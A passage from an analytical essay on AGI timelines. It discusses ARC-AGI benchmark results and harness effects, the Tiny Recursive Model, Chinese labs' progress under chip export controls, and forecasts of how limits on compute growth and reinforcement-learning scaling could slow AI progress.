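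Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new idea would not make AGI remote. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If the last great advance was a years ago, one version of the rule gives the chance of waiting more than another t years as:

a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that it comes sooner. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old:

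| An advance as large as | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander points to the first column, where the waits are about as long as many people expect AGI to take with language models alone. He adds that the wait may be shorter because the field now has far more researchers. But the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as big as the transformer, or more than 48 for one as big as deep learning. It also estimates the time until the next advance of that size, which might not be the one AGI needs.

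His point about hardware is stronger. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he says that companies spent most of that time scaling up. Since they now have the data centres, a laboratory that believed in a new method could train a very large model with it almost at once. He expects that if scaling stopped working, there would be a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the alternatives they already knew about. The delay would be longer if none of those alternatives worked.

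### What the ARC-AGI tests found

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning rather than stored knowledge. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to continue a pattern around an obstacle. Each task has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help much.

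Ordinary people can do this. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original test, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers showed each task to between two and ten members of the public and kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved.

In May 2025, a score of 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 seemed to support the critics. By 9 July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. In fourteen months, models went from failing nearly every task to solving nearly every one, and they were still language models.

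This is strong evidence against the view that language models could not work out unfamiliar rules. It doesn't show that larger training runs were responsible, because companies also improved the methods for training reasoning models and the software around them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes much of the success on the first two tests to that software.

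The third version is a set of small video games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a series of moves. People could solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6, which had done well on the puzzles, scored only 7.8% on the games in July.

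### One model with two scores

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry written notes from one move to the next, but has to decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features designed by OpenAI. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

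| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. In the games it solved both ways, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

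So Astra could already learn these games, but in the Standard harness it lost many points because it didn't keep track of what it had worked out. Fairly ordinary engineering fixed this without more computing power or a new theory of intelligence, and the better runs were cheaper.

But the software was not enough without a good model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's score, which was still far from perfect. A fair comparison of the models uses the Standard harness, where the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra in about two months. Many reports, including The Next Web's, instead compared GPT-5.6's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of the new model and the two features.

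People disagree about which harness tests AGI better. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the simple interface. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. A person who forgot every thought after each move, except what they had written down, would probably do badly too. The 99.9% score is therefore a better measure of what Astra can do, and the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

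### Did Astra learn as efficiently as a person?

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize expected even a model that solved the games to need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

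This result is a serious problem for the claim that models cannot learn efficiently, because ARC Prize had chosen the number of actions as its measure of learning efficiency. But the count excludes anything learned before the game, and Astra had trained on far more text and practice problems than anyone could get through in a lifetime, while the human players had only their ordinary experience. Astra is still a very inefficient learner if Chollet's definition includes all earlier experience, but it has matched people on this test if the definition includes only experience of the new task.

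OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, and the scores cannot rule this out. The organisers published 25 of them, and Sutskever had already suggested that companies build exercises around well-known tests. Google and Anthropic had models above 97% by 10 November, according to ARC Prize, although its table does not list the harness. The idea behind Astra's result was therefore either easy to copy or already familiar to all three companies.

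LeCun thinks that AI needs a model of how the world behaves, and Marcus has long wanted neural networks combined with symbolic rules. In its notes, Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, then others to deal with guards and moving patrols. This behaviour did not require replacing the language model with a separate symbolic system. A small language model that also played by writing and running code, in Python, won the first milestone prize in a public contest on these games (ARC Prize, 2026).

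ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major advance but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most human work has neither.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Some of these puzzles can be solved without a huge model. In 2025 the researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million weights, far fewer than even AlexNet. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than twice the 3.0% of May 2025. It won ARC Prize's first prize for papers that year.

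TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers for its intermediate work. One small network updates those numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. TRM needs fewer weights partly because running the network many times in sequence does more computation with each weight.

TRM also has much less to learn than a language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it only on puzzles of this kind, including the worked examples that come with the test tasks, and on many altered copies of these puzzles. She had to train separate versions for Sudoku and mazes. TRM cannot read a sentence, and the version trained on these puzzles can only work with coloured grids.

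TRM's success is good evidence that a clever design can replace a great deal of scale on a narrow task, but weak evidence that the same is true of AGI, because a general system needs to know about many more things. Byrnes could reply that an AGI would learn those things for itself after training. TRM doesn't test this, since it cannot handle a new kind of problem without further training.

Another prize-winning entry, CompressARC, is closer to what Chollet had in mind. It learns each puzzle from scratch, using only that puzzle's examples. It scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. General models have since passed 90% on both tests, so for now the large systems are far ahead even on puzzles meant to favour efficient learning.

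### What each side expects next

Sutskever expects current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", and a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. His forecast will be hard to judge from AI companies' revenue, which he thinks could be enormous even after progress stalls. His doubt about a hundredfold increase in training compute is easier to test. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will use 100 times as much as Grok 4 did around the middle of 2028. If a model trained on that scale by the same basic method could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee, that would be strong evidence against his view.

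Byrnes makes a more definite prediction, that language models will never write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. One clear success would refute him, but failure would be weaker evidence that he is right, because few people can do it either, and a company also needs customers and some luck. His positive claim would be strongly supported if a small group trained a system from scratch on a few chips, without human text to imitate, and it learned to do work that language models can't. He expects this to take 5 to 25 years from 2025, so a lack of results by 2030 would be little evidence against him.

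Alexander expects progress to continue at about its present rate, either because language models keep improving or because a new method takes over where they stop. A stall of several years, despite plenty of chips and laboratories trying everything they could think of, would be strong evidence that he was wrong. No such stall has happened so far.

ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. The most informative result may be the score on the day a new test appears, before companies can prepare for it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in a little over five months, which supports the view that scaling and steady engineering will close every gap. But the models that did badly in March were already good at the earlier puzzles, which is what Chollet would expect if their skill did not carry over to a new kind of task.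 If scores on the next test also start near zero, the models will still lack the ability to learn that Chollet distinguishes from skill.

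## What happens to AI progress when computing power is scarce?

If hardware is the main limit on AI progress, a laboratory that cannot get enough chips should fall behind, and AI as a whole should improve more slowly when the supply of chips grows more slowly. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Chinese companies have continued to build language models, so their progress is a rough test of the first prediction.

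### DeepSeek's training budget

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each stage and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
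| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

This figure covers renting chips for one successful run and leaves out salaries, failed runs, and the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to train. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research and development compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent about $24 million to $56 million on such compute, which is still only about 0.5% to 1.1% of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

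Some people doubted that DeepSeek had used as little computing power as it reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. The calculation relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it shows that the figures are consistent but doesn't independently verify them.

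*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and performed about as well or worse. V3's mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, about an eleventh of the 405 billion that Llama uses. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so this design is enough to explain the saving. Other laboratories had published the idea years earlier.

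DeepSeek says it is short of chips. Its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned that it could serve only limited traffic until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship its new Ascend systems in quantity, according to the South China Morning Post. This shortage of compute for running the model limits how many people can use it, but doesn't prevent DeepSeek from building one.

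It is less clear which chips trained DeepSeek's V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei chips, but the South China Morning Post wrote that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on US chips for training.

### How far behind are open models?

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs private. How far open-weight models trail the best private ones is therefore a rough measure of how far China trails the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from about three months between 2023 and October 2025.

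Epoch measured how far open models lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up even if it scores higher in only 5% of the resampled data. If its score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading models gain 14 points a year, so they gain 8 points in about seven months.

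Even seven months is short compared with the difference in training compute. Epoch's estimates for some of these models are:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

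Kimi K2.5 scored two points below GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. If compute alone determined capability, and the largest runs grew fivefold a year, Kimi would have performed like the best models from a year and a half before GPT-5. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for compute alone to explain Kimi's score.

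DeepSeek's training compute rose by only about a quarter from V3 to V3.2, but its score rose 13 points in eleven months, about as fast as scores at the frontier. Part of the gain came from using more compute to run the model, since V3.2 can reason at length before it answers and V3 could not.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. It also notes that the leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

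*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured a narrower skill, the ability to attack computer systems. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

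AISI warns that this narrowing may not last, because GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before April 2026, when two closed models made a large jump in cyber skills. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months on Epoch's own cyber index.

### Why followers need fewer chips

So companies with far less compute do fall behind, as the hardware view predicts, but by months rather than years. This short lag is not strong evidence that chips matter little, because Chinese and American laboratories have not worked in isolation.

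A follower can read about methods that other companies spent heavily to test. Suppose a leading laboratory tries a hundred ideas at a million dollars each and five work. Once those five are public, or someone guesses them from how a model behaves, a follower can test only those and save $95 million. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American laboratories can save money in the same way.

A follower can also distil a better model, and estimates of its training compute will then leave out the compute used to train the teacher, as with DistilBERT. Distillation may help more with common tasks than with the hardest ones. The British and American institutes jointly tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, and it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation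 as a possible reason. The test cannot confirm this, because a model trained with less compute might show the same pattern without distillation.

The controls have not cut China off from American chips either. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original controls. Chinese companies can also use chips they bought before a ban, rent computers in other countries, or buy from smugglers. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they have, so the experiment has no reliable measure of the shortage.

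Published ideas and distillation make Chinese companies' lag shorter than it would be if they had to discover everything themselves. Hidden chips make the shortage look more severe than it is. All three therefore make compute seem less important than it is. Other differences, such as American companies' higher revenue, could have the opposite effect, because they might leave Chinese companies behind even with equal access to chips.

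The comparison is also about catching up. A shortage that affected every laboratory would leave no leader for the others to copy.

### Can compute keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether such a general shortage was likely. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s or the use of solar power grew in the 2000s. The report considered four possible limits on this growth: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency, which restricts how fast a single run can go. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power and chips looked like the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported.

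The trend held for at least another year. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, it would have reached 5.3 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The same trend gives over 3 × 10²⁷ for late 2026. Epoch knows of no run that large, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because companies now disclose so little about training.

The supply of chips is easier to check. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from each of its chips, those TPUs could do this much in 100 days:

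2 million × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 34 times as many chips. If shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, one quarter's TPUs would be enough by about mid-2030. Chip production is therefore still compatible with Epoch's forecast, although a laboratory would have to use three months of Broadcom's output for a single run.

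Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. The largest run's share of new chips would double each year. If that share were 5% now, it would reach 100% in a little over four years, leaving no new chips for experiments or for serving users.

These figures measure arithmetic but not memory. A chip's memory often limits its speed, so a shortage of memory chips could slow AI progress even while the figures kept rising.

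Power is harder to expand than chip production. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's April 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts. That much power would be nearly twice the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* takes as its starting estimate for all AI data centers in the United States. A campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest under construction, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026.

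Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s and about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data center, and four to five for Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts. If compute grows fivefold a year, a company needs ten times as much every 17 months. If each tenfold increase takes four years to build, the company can only keep up that growth by ordering the next data center before it knows whether the last was worth the money. If it waits, growth falls to about 1.8-fold a year.

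Spending on chips has not had to grow as fast as their computing power, because performance per dollar rises 49% a year. At that rate, increasing computing power 2.5-fold in a year takes about 1.7 times the spending. Investors can keep funding this growth only while they expect AI to earn the money back. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, an update from September 2025, still finds growth to 2030 feasible and lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that companies cannot keep up the pace past about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, so an advance like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years.

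### A model of a compute slowdown

How much a compute slowdown would slow AI progress depends on whether better algorithms could make up for the missing compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithms could not, because researchers need compute to find better ones.

One measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and computing power also grew at a steady rate.

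In their model, compute raises the horizon in two ways. Developers use more of it to train each model, and they use more of it for experiments, which improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon grows as effective training compute to the power 0.454. For the return on experiments they cite an estimate of about 0.95, which means that algorithms improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows. If all compute grows fourfold a year:

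- Algorithms become 4^0.95 ≈ 3.7 times as efficient.
- Effective training compute grows 4 × 3.7 ≈ 15-fold.
- The horizon grows 15^0.454 ≈ 3.4-fold, which means it doubles about every seven months.

Slower growth in compute then reduces both effects:

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from algorithms | Growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.7× | 3.4× | 7 months |
| 2.5×, the growth in chip sales | 2.4× | 2.3× | 10 months |
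| 2× | 1.9× | 1.8× | 14 months |

If compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, it doubles half as often, so horizons also double half as often. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in the press, imply that its compute will keep growing at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under those forecasts, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a goal three doublings away arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings away 42 months late. All these dates start from the seven-month trend, so faster recent progress would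 bring them forward.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same method at several sizes, so differences in compute should explain most differences in horizon. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. However, they estimated most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and the gains seemed to weaken for the largest models. If that weakening is real, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

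The experiment shows that larger models trained by the same method do better. It does not test the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute grows, and the forecast depends heavily on that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues state that the assumption rules out a software-only singularity. Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast little, since halving the growth of compute then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that could do the researchers' work might change it much more.

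DeepSeek shows why the model cannot describe a single company. V3.2 gained as much as the frontier did with hardly any growth in training compute. Under the model, this is possible only if DeepSeek greatly increased its experiments or learned from those of others. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, METR predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that companies will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

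### Ord's forecast for 2027

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Ord thinks reasoning models are running out of gains that take little compute. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows that using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take another hundredfold increase, or 10,000 times as much training in total.

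Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from very little. In February 2026, Ord estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before using as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Further gains would then have to come mostly from longer answers, which companies must pay for every time someone uses the model. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", and scaling to be perhaps half as important as before.

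Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reasoning models owe much of their gain to longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, the slopes are estimated from a few points, and in one study a better training method more than doubled the slope. Epoch also notes that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Existing abilities become cheaper, but whoever first reaches a new one still has to pay the high price.

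*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects that people could have predicted the same slowdown in 2023, when pre-training was losing momentum, but reasoning models then appeared. It also calculates that progress would continue even if investment grew only as fast as the economy. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

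That calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if experiment compute grew much more slowly. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, algorithms would also improve only about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold gain in effective compute would take three and a half years instead of 1.6.
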